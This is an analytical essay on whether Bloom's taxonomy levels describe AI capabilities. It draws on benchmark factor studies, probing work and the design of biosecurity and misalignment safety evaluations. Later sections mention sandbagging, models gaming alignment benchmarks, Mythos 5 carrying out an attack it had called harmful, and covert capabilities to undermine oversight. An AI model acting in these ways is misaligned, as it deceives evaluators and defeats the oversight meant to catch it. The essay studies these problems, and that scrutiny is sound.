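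Finally, a higher-level question may only test recall if the model was trained on the answer. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (2024) uses the term "backward discrepancy" for cases where a model answers a deeper question correctly but fails a shallower one that leads up to it. In these cases, the answers to the deeper questions tended to be conceptual prose, which is easier to memorize than a precise procedure. In one example, Llama 3 70B correctly recalled a complex formula but couldn't apply it in the supposedly shallower question. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with their two algebra students, but an AI model has been exposed to far more material than any student.

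### Passing the higher item after failing the lower one

Average scores don't show how often an AI model passes the higher-level item on a passage after failing the lower-level one. For models as for students, this is the result that matters most for judging whether abilities form a ladder.

Suppose two models each answer a recall item and a reasoning item on 100 passages. Both get 70 recall items and 60 reasoning items right:

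| | Model A: reasoning right | Model A: reasoning wrong | Model B: reasoning right | Model B: reasoning wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall right | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Recall wrong | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Models A and B each fail 30 recall items. Model A also fails the matching reasoning item every time, as a strict ladder predicts, while Model B passes it every time. If success on one item were unrelated to success on the other, a model would pass 18 of the 30 matching reasoning items. A benchmark that reports only averages would give Models A and B identical results.

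IndustrialKnowEval has the right design for this test, with 9,554 passages that have a question at every level, but Wang and colleagues report only averages for them. The models got 70.6% of the memory items and 78.0% of the comprehension items right, so they passed comprehension after failing memory on at least 7.4% of passages, or a quarter of their memory failures. They would also get a quarter of four-option items right by guessing, so we can't learn much from this minimum.

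Using the same passage for both items isn't enough either, because the comprehension item may not need the fact that the memory item asks for. Free-text answers would make lucky guesses rarer, and asking each question several times would help catch slips, though slips may be less common than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each reasoning item five times, it gave five right answers or five wrong ones on 89% of the items.

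Chen and colleagues come closest to reporting the test. They calculated how often success at one level followed failure at another, and found rates between 0% and 34%. These rates can't describe individual models on individual scenarios, so the low figures don't show that the levels form a ladder. In teaching, DeepSeek-V3 failed 30.1% of the Remember items, and its Analyze score was 20.5 points higher than its Remember score. It must therefore have passed the Analyze item after failing the Remember item on at least 20.5% of the scenarios. That is at least 68% of its Remember failures, twice the highest rate reported.

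The published rates probably pool all eight models, which makes the levels look more closely connected. Mixtral, for example, scored near chance at every level in teaching, so it added many scenarios with failures at several levels. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that passing a higher level after failing a lower one was more common than the reverse.

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested whether students and models that answered a mathematics question correctly had also answered its prerequisite questions correctly. They used 4,118 questions that students had answered, and identified the prerequisites from a state curriculum. When students answered a question correctly, they had all of its prerequisites right in 72.7% of cases. For the best of eight models, a version of Qwen3, the figure was 48.2%, although the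 model was more accurate than the students overall.

Part of that difference may come from how prerequisites were counted. A question had 16 prerequisites on average, and the models answered all of them, but each student had attempted only some of the questions. If unattempted prerequisites don't count, students had fewer chances to fail one.

The rates for single prerequisites are more informative:

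| | All questions | Prerequisites of questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3 | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 85% |

Students who got an advanced question right were much more likely than usual to know its prerequisites, but for the models, a right answer made almost no difference. We would expect this if the models' successes on advanced questions didn't depend on the simpler ones. But the student figures combine more than 18,000 people of varying ability, and those who get an advanced question right are generally the stronger students, who do better on everything. A single model has no such mixture. The students' higher rate could therefore come from general ability, the same alternative explanation that Madaus and colleagues found for the links between Bloom's levels.

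## What structure does AI performance show, and does it match the levels?

One AI model's scores can't show whether recall and analysis are separate abilities, just as one student's scores can't. Researchers therefore treat many models as a group of test-takers and check whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

Their main tool is factor analysis, which is used to find a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could have produced the correlations between benchmarks. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in the benchmark's scores that the factor explains. For two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7, the shares are 81% and 49%, or 65% on average. Some researchers use principal component analysis instead, which summarizes the scores in a similar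 way but doesn't separate ability from noise.

If Bloom's levels were separate abilities in models, recall tasks from different subjects should load on one factor and analysis tasks on another.

### Why models aren't like students

A sample of students usually contains people of about the same age, but a sample of models is more like one that mixes six-year-olds with eighteen-year-olds. The older children would do better at everything, so all the tests would correlate, even if vocabulary and arithmetic were barely related within any one age group. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that test scores correlate across models for a similar reason. Developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, so later models do better at everything. He adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies optimize for benchmarks they already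 know.

A model's size can raise the correlations between tasks, much as age does in children. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured this effect across 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predicted by parameter count. So size explains some of the overlap but not most. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. This may account for some of the remaining correlation.

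The samples also contain far fewer independent cases than their sizes suggest. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Many were fine-tuned versions, mergers or compressed copies of a few base models. A thousand variants of one base model mostly provide information about that model, so a margin of error calculated as if they were a thousand independent cases is much too small.

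### The first factor studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation. They concluded that language models' capabilities "are not monolithic". The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models.

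The language modeling factor may partly reflect how the tasks are scored. Its main tasks measure how well a model predicts the next word of a text, while most other tasks require it to answer questions. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modeling, which makes sense if that training makes a model less likely to simply continue a text.

These results are more compatible with a general factor than they look. Three correlated factors split what the tasks have in common, so none looks dominant. But the 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so a single principal component would have explained at least 57% of the variation.

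Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names. They expected 12 tests to show four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, namely fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. This four-ability model did not give an interpretable result. They instead found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

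In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance. This difference is partly because benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of items, which makes their scores very reliable. The average correlation was 0.73 among all 12 tests and 0.63 among the six shortest, which is still higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for people.

### How dominant is the general factor?

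Later studies mostly give one factor an even larger share. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes a first component that represents general capability, followed by smaller ones for reasoning and programming. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor across ten widely used benchmarks. These are the shares explained by the largest factor or component, with Kearns as the source for the 2024 figures:

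| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Largest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

A general factor covers only what the benchmarks test. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is weak evidence of a separate ability, but it is a reason to test more models.

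Krakauer argues that the general factor is now splitting. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. The last group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variation on average, so the 64% is hard to distinguish from noise.

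Kearns has a better argument against a single factor. His first analysis of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks also found a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and tracked model size. He then rescaled the scores, because an extra point means more near the top of a test than in the middle. On the new scale, going from 90% to 93% counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%. After the rescaling, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

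He attributes the improvement to separating a model's size from its capabilities. But the factor also split, into 41% and 37%, when he rescaled the scores without including size. So the rescaling produced the split, and whether models have one main ability or two depends partly on how a researcher treats scores near the ceiling.

Hardy and colleagues used answers to individual items from six benchmarks to compare six possible structures. They preferred a model with one general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. A model with only the general factor predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Adding the benchmark factors raised the AUC to 0.95.

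They also randomly shuffled items between benchmarks and found that the more flexible structures could still fit well. In the German mathematics study by Harks and colleagues, by contrast, arbitrary groups of items gave no improvement over a single ability. If arbitrary groups of AI benchmark items can fit well, good fit is weak evidence that the real groups correspond to abilities.

### Does any factor look like a Bloom level?

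None of these studies sorted its tasks by Bloom level, but Burnell and colleagues labeled each task in advance with the main human ability it seemed to require. The factors only partly matched these labels. A test of facts from Wikipedia loaded on the comprehension factor, alongside news summarization tasks. TruthfulQA, which they had labeled as domain knowledge, loaded on the reasoning factor.

The tests that Ilić and Gignac assigned to fluid reasoning didn't group together either. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, correlated at 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test from the same category but at 0.95 with a reading test from a different category. In both studies, recall shared a factor with reading instead of having its own.

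The closest resemblance to Bloom's taxonomy is therefore a rough split between knowledge and reading on one side and mathematics and reasoning on the other. But this could easily reflect subject matter instead. Nearly all the mathematics and reasoning tasks in Ilić and Gignac's data are mathematics, and topics separate human test-takers better than kinds of thinking do. Krakauer's small second component doesn't follow the levels any better, since it groups GSM8K's word problems with programming and places them opposite the harder problems of MATH, another mathematics benchmark.

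Training methods also create structure that has no counterpart in the taxonomy. In the data from Hardy and colleagues, models that used a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions and lower on one for solving puzzles in long stories. Scores on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, rose with model size, while scores on the factors specific to two reasoning benchmarks hardly did. Hardy and colleagues suggest that bigger models gain knowledge but get diminishing returns in complex reasoning, but this doesn't follow from their results. These factors contain only what is left after accounting for the general factor, which grew strongly with size and also drives the reasoning scores. Many MMLU-Pro questions also need reasoning.

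The evidence against Bloom's levels is indirect because it comes from tasks that were not designed to separate the levels and may fail to do so. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides broad factors such as reasoning into several narrower skills, so a different set of tasks might reveal more structure. A direct test would need recall and analysis items in the same format across several subjects, and enough distinct models to compare correlations between scores. It could then show whether recall in metallurgy correlates more strongly with recall in aerospace or with analysis in metallurgy. IndustrialKnowEval has suitable source passages, but its 18 models are too few for a confident answer.

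### Rating tasks on many scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each item on 18 scales, whereas Bloom's taxonomy usually gives each item one label. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small samples of benchmark items. It lists 16 of the scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension and five kinds of knowledge. GPT-4o uses a written rubric to rate every item from 0 to 5 on each scale. The question about what an editorial on steel tariffs takes for granted might get 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for social science and 0 for spatial reasoning.

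This way, the rater doesn't have to choose between labels that are both partly right. Researchers can also use a model's past successes and failures to learn which demands it can meet, then estimate its chance of success on an item with a new combination of demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power for unseen items, including items from new benchmarks. Predicting results on unseen items is a more useful test of a scheme than any in the factor studies, and a scheme can clearly fail it.

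A single AI rater can repeat its own mistakes, so the ratings need checking against those of human experts and other models. Good predictions also don't show that the 18 scales measure 18 different things. If GPT-4o gives items that look hard higher ratings on every scale, the ratings will predict failure even if they all reflect one overall impression of difficulty. Having the same rater also give each item a single difficulty score would show how much the full set of scales improves on that score. In the Brazilian medical exams, human judges' direct ratings of difficulty predicted actual difficulty better than their ratings of cognitive level did.

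### How long a task takes a person

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

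Longer tasks should be harder because they give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. If the chance is 5% in every stretch of work that would take a person ten minutes, the agent will finish 74% of one-hour tasks but only 29% of four-hour tasks.

Time is easier to measure than cognitive level, but measuring it still takes judgment. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality testing. Averaging only the successful attempts can also make a hard task look shorter than it is, because it leaves out the people who gave up. METR thinks its times are longer than an expert who already knew the project would need. The resulting horizons are quite uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

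The order holds on average but not task by task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of this length, it would always succeed on only 1.6% of them and always fail on another 1.6%. Random mistakes that accumulate with time therefore can't be the main explanation, and something about a task that its length doesn't capture matters a great deal.

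Time horizons also vary widely between fields, so an agent's horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to how long a legal or medical task it can handle. Within software, the estimates have been fairly stable. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error, though about two thirds of the tasks were the same. The collection also has few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

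### How easily someone can check the answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) divide tasks differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a trade policy is wise. Developers can train a model on millions of checkable problems and reward right answers automatically, which is a plausible reason for faster improvement on such tasks.

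Tasks at the same Bloom level can differ in how checkable their outputs are. Proving a theorem and writing a poem could both count as Create, but software can fully check a formal proof and not a poem. This difference may explain why models do well on some tasks at the top of the taxonomy and badly on others. A single score for Create would hide that variation.

METR's results give this view some support. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. But this drop may come from the stricter scoring, since code can pass every test and still be badly documented.

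Checkability also orders tasks more crudely than the alternatives do. It separates two broad kinds of task but doesn't rank an easy equation against an unsolved problem, since both may have answers that are easy to check. Many tasks fall between the two kinds. A medical diagnosis may be checkable only months later, and the quality of a summary depends partly on accuracy and partly on taste. Judges would need a rule for such cases before anyone could measure their agreement, and predictions for new tasks would depend on that rule.

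### Reading the level from inside a model

A model might represent Bloom's levels internally even if they don't show up in its scores. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, looked for such a representation in four small open models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from those numbers. For each possible label, it multiplies the numbers by a set of weights and adds the results to get a score, then picks the label with the highest score. Researchers set the weights using examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. Because the probe is simple, success suggests that the numbers already contained the information in an accessible form.

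Raimondi and Gabbrielli took 1,128 questions, 188 for each level of the revised taxonomy, from a set of computer science students' queries and from EduQG, a collection of educational questions. They trained probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached about 95%, compared with 17% for random guessing. In most of the models, it passed 90% around the fifth of more than 30 layers. Most mistakes were between neighboring levels.

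Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the models represent cognitive complexity, and that this validates Bloom's taxonomy as a framework for auditing AI. But the probes may instead be detecting wording that correlates with the labels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli checked for this in two ways. First, they compared question length across levels and found no significant difference, although the result was borderline (p = 0.053). Second, they trained classifiers on the text alone. One that used word frequencies was right 73% of the time, and one that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning, was right 61%.

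The word-frequency classifier's 73% shows that most of the labels in this dataset can be predicted from wording alone. In the biology items that Larsen and colleagues studied, knowing the prompt word barely improved a guess at the level, so the questions in this dataset seem unusually easy to sort by their words. The probes' higher score of 95% might reflect cognitive demand, but it could also be higher just because the language model gives them a richer description of the text. The classifier ignores word order, while the language model also represents grammar, phrasing and topic.

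Combining two datasets creates another possible shortcut. If three levels came mostly from the students' queries and three from EduQG, a probe that detected only the source could raise its accuracy from 17% to 33%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't give the mix of sources at each level, and they didn't train a probe on one dataset and test it on the other, which would be the simplest check.

The probe's 95% accuracy is also suspiciously high for a property that people find hard to judge. With six equally common levels, that accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.94, whereas the trained coders in Larsen's study agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70. So the probe has probably learned how those particular questions are written or labeled.

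The pattern of mistakes is weaker evidence of a real order than it looks. Each probe had about 226 test questions, so 95% accuracy leaves only about 11 mistakes. Neighboring levels also often share vocabulary, which could explain why the probes confuse them. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also found that the average positions of neighboring levels moved further apart in later layers. But the numbers inside these models tend to grow from layer to layer, which would spread out almost any two groups of questions.

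Bloom's example of two algebra students, only one of whom had seen the problem before, suggests a better test. Researchers could train a model on the answers to some questions but not others, then compare the probe's output for the two sets. If the probe tracks what the model has to do to answer, questions with memorized answers should move toward Remember. If the probe assigns them the same level as before, it is responding to the question itself.

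Even a probe that passed this test wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge this and suggest altering the relevant internal activity to see whether the model's answers change. The probe also wouldn't show that the levels are separate abilities, since a person can tell a chess problem from a crossword without being able to solve either.

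## Can safety evaluations rely on lower and higher cognitive tiers?

Safety evaluators can't directly test for many of the abilities that worry them, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the test itself would be too dangerous. They instead give models safer tasks, such as exam questions about virology, and infer from the results what else the models can do. They rarely use Bloom's labels, but their tasks fall into similar tiers, from recalling facts to troubleshooting a failed experiment to planning a long project.

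### Risk thresholds describe consequences

AI companies also sort models by how dangerous they are, which is easy to confuse with sorting tasks by the thinking they require. Their safety frameworks set risk thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stricter testing or safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This threshold is the same whether models cause the doubling by having brilliant ideas or by running thousands of routine experiments.

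Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also updates a threshold for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI has one for cybersecurity. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on the Astra model in August after the model crossed a "critical" threshold. "Critical" ranks how much damage a model could do, and doesn't imply that the model first had to master an easier kind of thinking.

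People can disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold without disagreeing about its cognitive level. Anthropic concluded that its models hadn't yet doubled the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sorting research tasks into recall and analysis wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about how much faster the work gets done.

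Cognitive tiers become relevant again when a company looks for evidence that a model is close to a threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the language model Beam among the best models on a test of virology troubleshooting, but warns that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Evaluators use several kinds of inference to get from knowledge to capability.

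### What each inference needs

| What an evaluator concludes | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| "It fails the simple test, so it lacks the advanced ability." | The simple ability is a prerequisite for the advanced one |
| "It passes the simple test, so it may have the advanced ability." | The two abilities are strongly correlated across models |
| "It judges correctly, so it will act correctly." | Models act on the judgments they give when asked |

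Prerequisites and correlations are easy to confuse. Suppose every model that can plan a dangerous experiment knows the basic terms of biology, but so do hundreds of models that can't plan one. Failing a vocabulary test then rules out the planning ability, but passing is only weak evidence of it. Conversely, two abilities can be strongly correlated even though a few models have one without the other, and those models may be the ones that matter for safety.

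Research on people gives little support to the idea that each of Bloom's levels is a prerequisite for the next, and DeepSeek-V3 often passed analysis questions after failing recall questions about the same scenarios. A safety screen can still work without the whole hierarchy, as long as the particular test it uses measures something that the particular dangerous ability requires.

### When the prerequisite has exceptions

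Suppose evaluators screen 100 models with a cheap test and clear every model that fails it. Unknown to them, 20 of the models have a dangerous ability. These are invented results:

| | Fails the screen (cleared) | Passes the screen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the dangerous ability | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Lacks it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The evaluators clear 62 models, two of which (about 3%) are dangerous. Under a strict hierarchy none would be, because no model could have the dangerous ability without passing the screen. The screen is still useful, since it cuts the share of dangerous models from 20% overall to 3% among those cleared. But a model that fails the screen only probably lacks the dangerous ability, and whether that is good enough depends on how bad one mistake would be.

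Of the 38 models that pass, 18 (47%) are dangerous. So it is fair to conclude that a model that passes may have the ability, but concluding that it does would be wrong slightly more often than right. The correlation between passing and being dangerous is 0.54 here, which is enough for deciding which models to test further, but not for deciding what a model can do.

The same screen becomes less reassuring as dangerous models become more common. Suppose 80 of the 100 models have the ability, and the screen still misses one in ten of them and clears three quarters of the rest. It then clears 8 dangerous models and 15 harmless ones, so 35% of the cleared models are dangerous, even though the test hasn't changed. An evaluator who learned to trust it on weaker models could easily keep trusting it for too long.

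The example also assumes that someone knows the miss rate. Two misses out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If the screen missed 30% of dangerous models, six of the 66 cleared models (9%) would be dangerous. Even a screen that caught all 20 might still miss one dangerous model in eight. Real evaluators have few models they know to be dangerous, and several of those may be variants of the same base model, so their estimates will be less reliable than these.

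### Tests of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early screen, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity meant as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Because a model answers by picking an option, the test mostly shows whether the model can recognize a correct fact or work one out.

A model can fail such a test even if it has the knowledge. It may refuse to answer, which a scoring program will usually count as a wrong answer, or it may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model that doesn't know a fact may also be able to look it up, as the Gemini model did when it was tested on Hakka culture. So if a benchmark tests models without a search tool but people use them with one, a model that fails the benchmark may still be able to supply the facts it tests.

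Li and colleagues also proposed using WMDP to check unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. This is a reasonable use, but it makes it harder to infer from a failing score that a model can't help with practical work. Suppose every ordinary model that fails WMDP is no help with practical work, and a developer then trains a strong model until it fails too. The ordinary models are a poor guide to this one, because they failed for lack of general ability, whereas this model failed because the developer trained it to. The developer has to show separately that the training also removed the practical ability.

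The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, came out in 2025 and aims at a higher tier. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the leading model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who labeled 23 benchmarks by Bloom level.)

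In the version of VCT that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones. Flipping a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time. A model therefore can't get a high score by luck, so a high VCT score is a better warning sign than a high score on a four-option test.

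But a low score is harder to interpret, as with any all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets 35% of the ten-statement questions right may still judge 90% of single statements correctly, so a person who asked about one statement at a time would usually get a correct answer.

Evaluators also sometimes run only part of the test. Of the 279 questions, 172 need images, and the Beam results cover only the other 107. *Beam Model Technical Report* rightly cautions against reading these results as scores on the full benchmark. The missing questions matter especially to anyone trying to rule out practical help, since much laboratory troubleshooting starts with looking at something.

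### From answers to laboratory work

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models that do well on such questions help people who know little biology. Both compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. They used many of the same models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain why the results look so different.

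| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions, coding and design tasks on a computer | Five hands-on laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Core workflow completed by 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without |

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT. Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little trouble getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

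This shows that people can get biological knowledge out of a model, which isn't trivial. But it isn't independent evidence that VCT predicts practical ability, because VCT was itself one of the outcomes. Suppose a model gets 40% of a test right and a novice with a search engine gets 10%. A second novice who copies the model's answers will be four times as accurate as the first without having learned anything. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so even on written questions, people didn't get all the information the models could provide. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice tasks, so their individual habits may have affected the results a lot.

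*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work directly. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI and given goals but no instructions. The staff judging the results didn't know who had used AI. The tasks stood in for steps in producing a virus, and the main outcome was whether participants completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The team chose the models partly for their high scores on VCT and similar benchmarks, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

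Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few completions, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

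Other results favor AI slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps come in sequence and the same people count at each one, so a few participants who started sooner could raise the rates at most steps.

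The factor of 1.4 in the laboratory isn't quite comparable with the factor of 4.16 on the computer, because 55.3% of people managed cell culture without AI, and even a perfect assistant could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. We therefore can't conclude from the smaller factor alone that most of the benefit disappears in the laboratory. But the core workflow left far more room for improvement, and novices with AI did no better there than those without it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, which overestimated both groups, but the one with AI by much more.

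Hong and colleagues suggest explanations involving both the participants and the models. Benchmarks like VCT use questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since about 40% of them never uploaded an image. But the models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. A high VCT score evidently didn't guarantee that a model could do the specific analysis the work required.

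The models in the trial passed the knowledge tests but gave novices at most a modest advantage, which is a good reason not to infer that a model would enable an attack because it passes. The trial can't show how strongly VCT scores correlate with practical help, because participants used only models from leading companies that had been chosen for performing well. Measuring the correlation would require giving some participants much weaker models. If those models didn't help participants or even hindered them, the correlation could still be strong.

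Neither study tests whether a model that fails VCT must be unable to help. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which hints that a model could fail VCT and still help. It might get the written questions wrong but help a novice quite a lot by finding the right video. This is speculative, but written troubleshooting knowledge may not be what limits a beginner at the bench, so the prerequisite needs its own evidence.

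Both studies are also becoming dated, since the models they tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A skilled user, or a newer model connected to laboratory tools, might get much further. Both studies are about biology, so they are not evidence about WMDP's chemistry questions, where the practical obstacles may be different.

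### Judging and acting

An evaluator can ask a model whether an action would be harmful, which Bloom's scheme would call an Evaluate item, but the model may not act on its answer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that, in experiments reconstructing a security incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often carried out an attack that it called harmful when asked about it separately.

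Bloom's taxonomy covers what people know and how they think, while a separate scheme covers attitudes and values. A model could have every ability in Bloom's taxonomy and still not use its judgment when it's busy with a hard task, and no score on judgment items, however high, could reveal this.

A developer can also improve a model's answers without improving its conduct. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. To show that answers predict conduct, evaluators would have to place a model in many situations where it can act, record what it does, ask it about the same situations separately, and report how often its answers match its actions. Bad answers would be informative even without this experiment, because a model that openly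 approves of an attack is clearly a problem.

### Safety cases that rest on inability

An argument that AI models are safe can depend heavily on what the models can't do. Anthropic's August report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, ones with goals or habits their developers didn't intend, was low as of mid-July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

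Anthropic's case also relies on monitoring and on how the company trains its models, but much of it depends on the models' limited capability. That part is close to inferring that a model lacks an ability because it fails the test, but about sabotage and deception rather than virology.

The LessWrong reader's guide *making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies the most important claim in Anthropic's case as the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Several other claims depend on it. Anthropic hasn't seen certain kinds of severe misconduct, and it treats this as evidence that they are rare, assuming that a model couldn't have hidden them. If that assumption is wrong, a clean record is no longer good evidence. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes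 and that they might change suddenly as models grow.

The guide also describes an argument that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe because they would have to get many things right. This protection can disappear quickly as models improve. If a plan has ten steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of finishing the whole plan from 11% to 60%. An evaluator who looked only at single steps might think little had changed.

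Inability is also getting harder to show. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. If a model fails hard tasks, it probably can't do harder ones. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't set a bound. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks, relying partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

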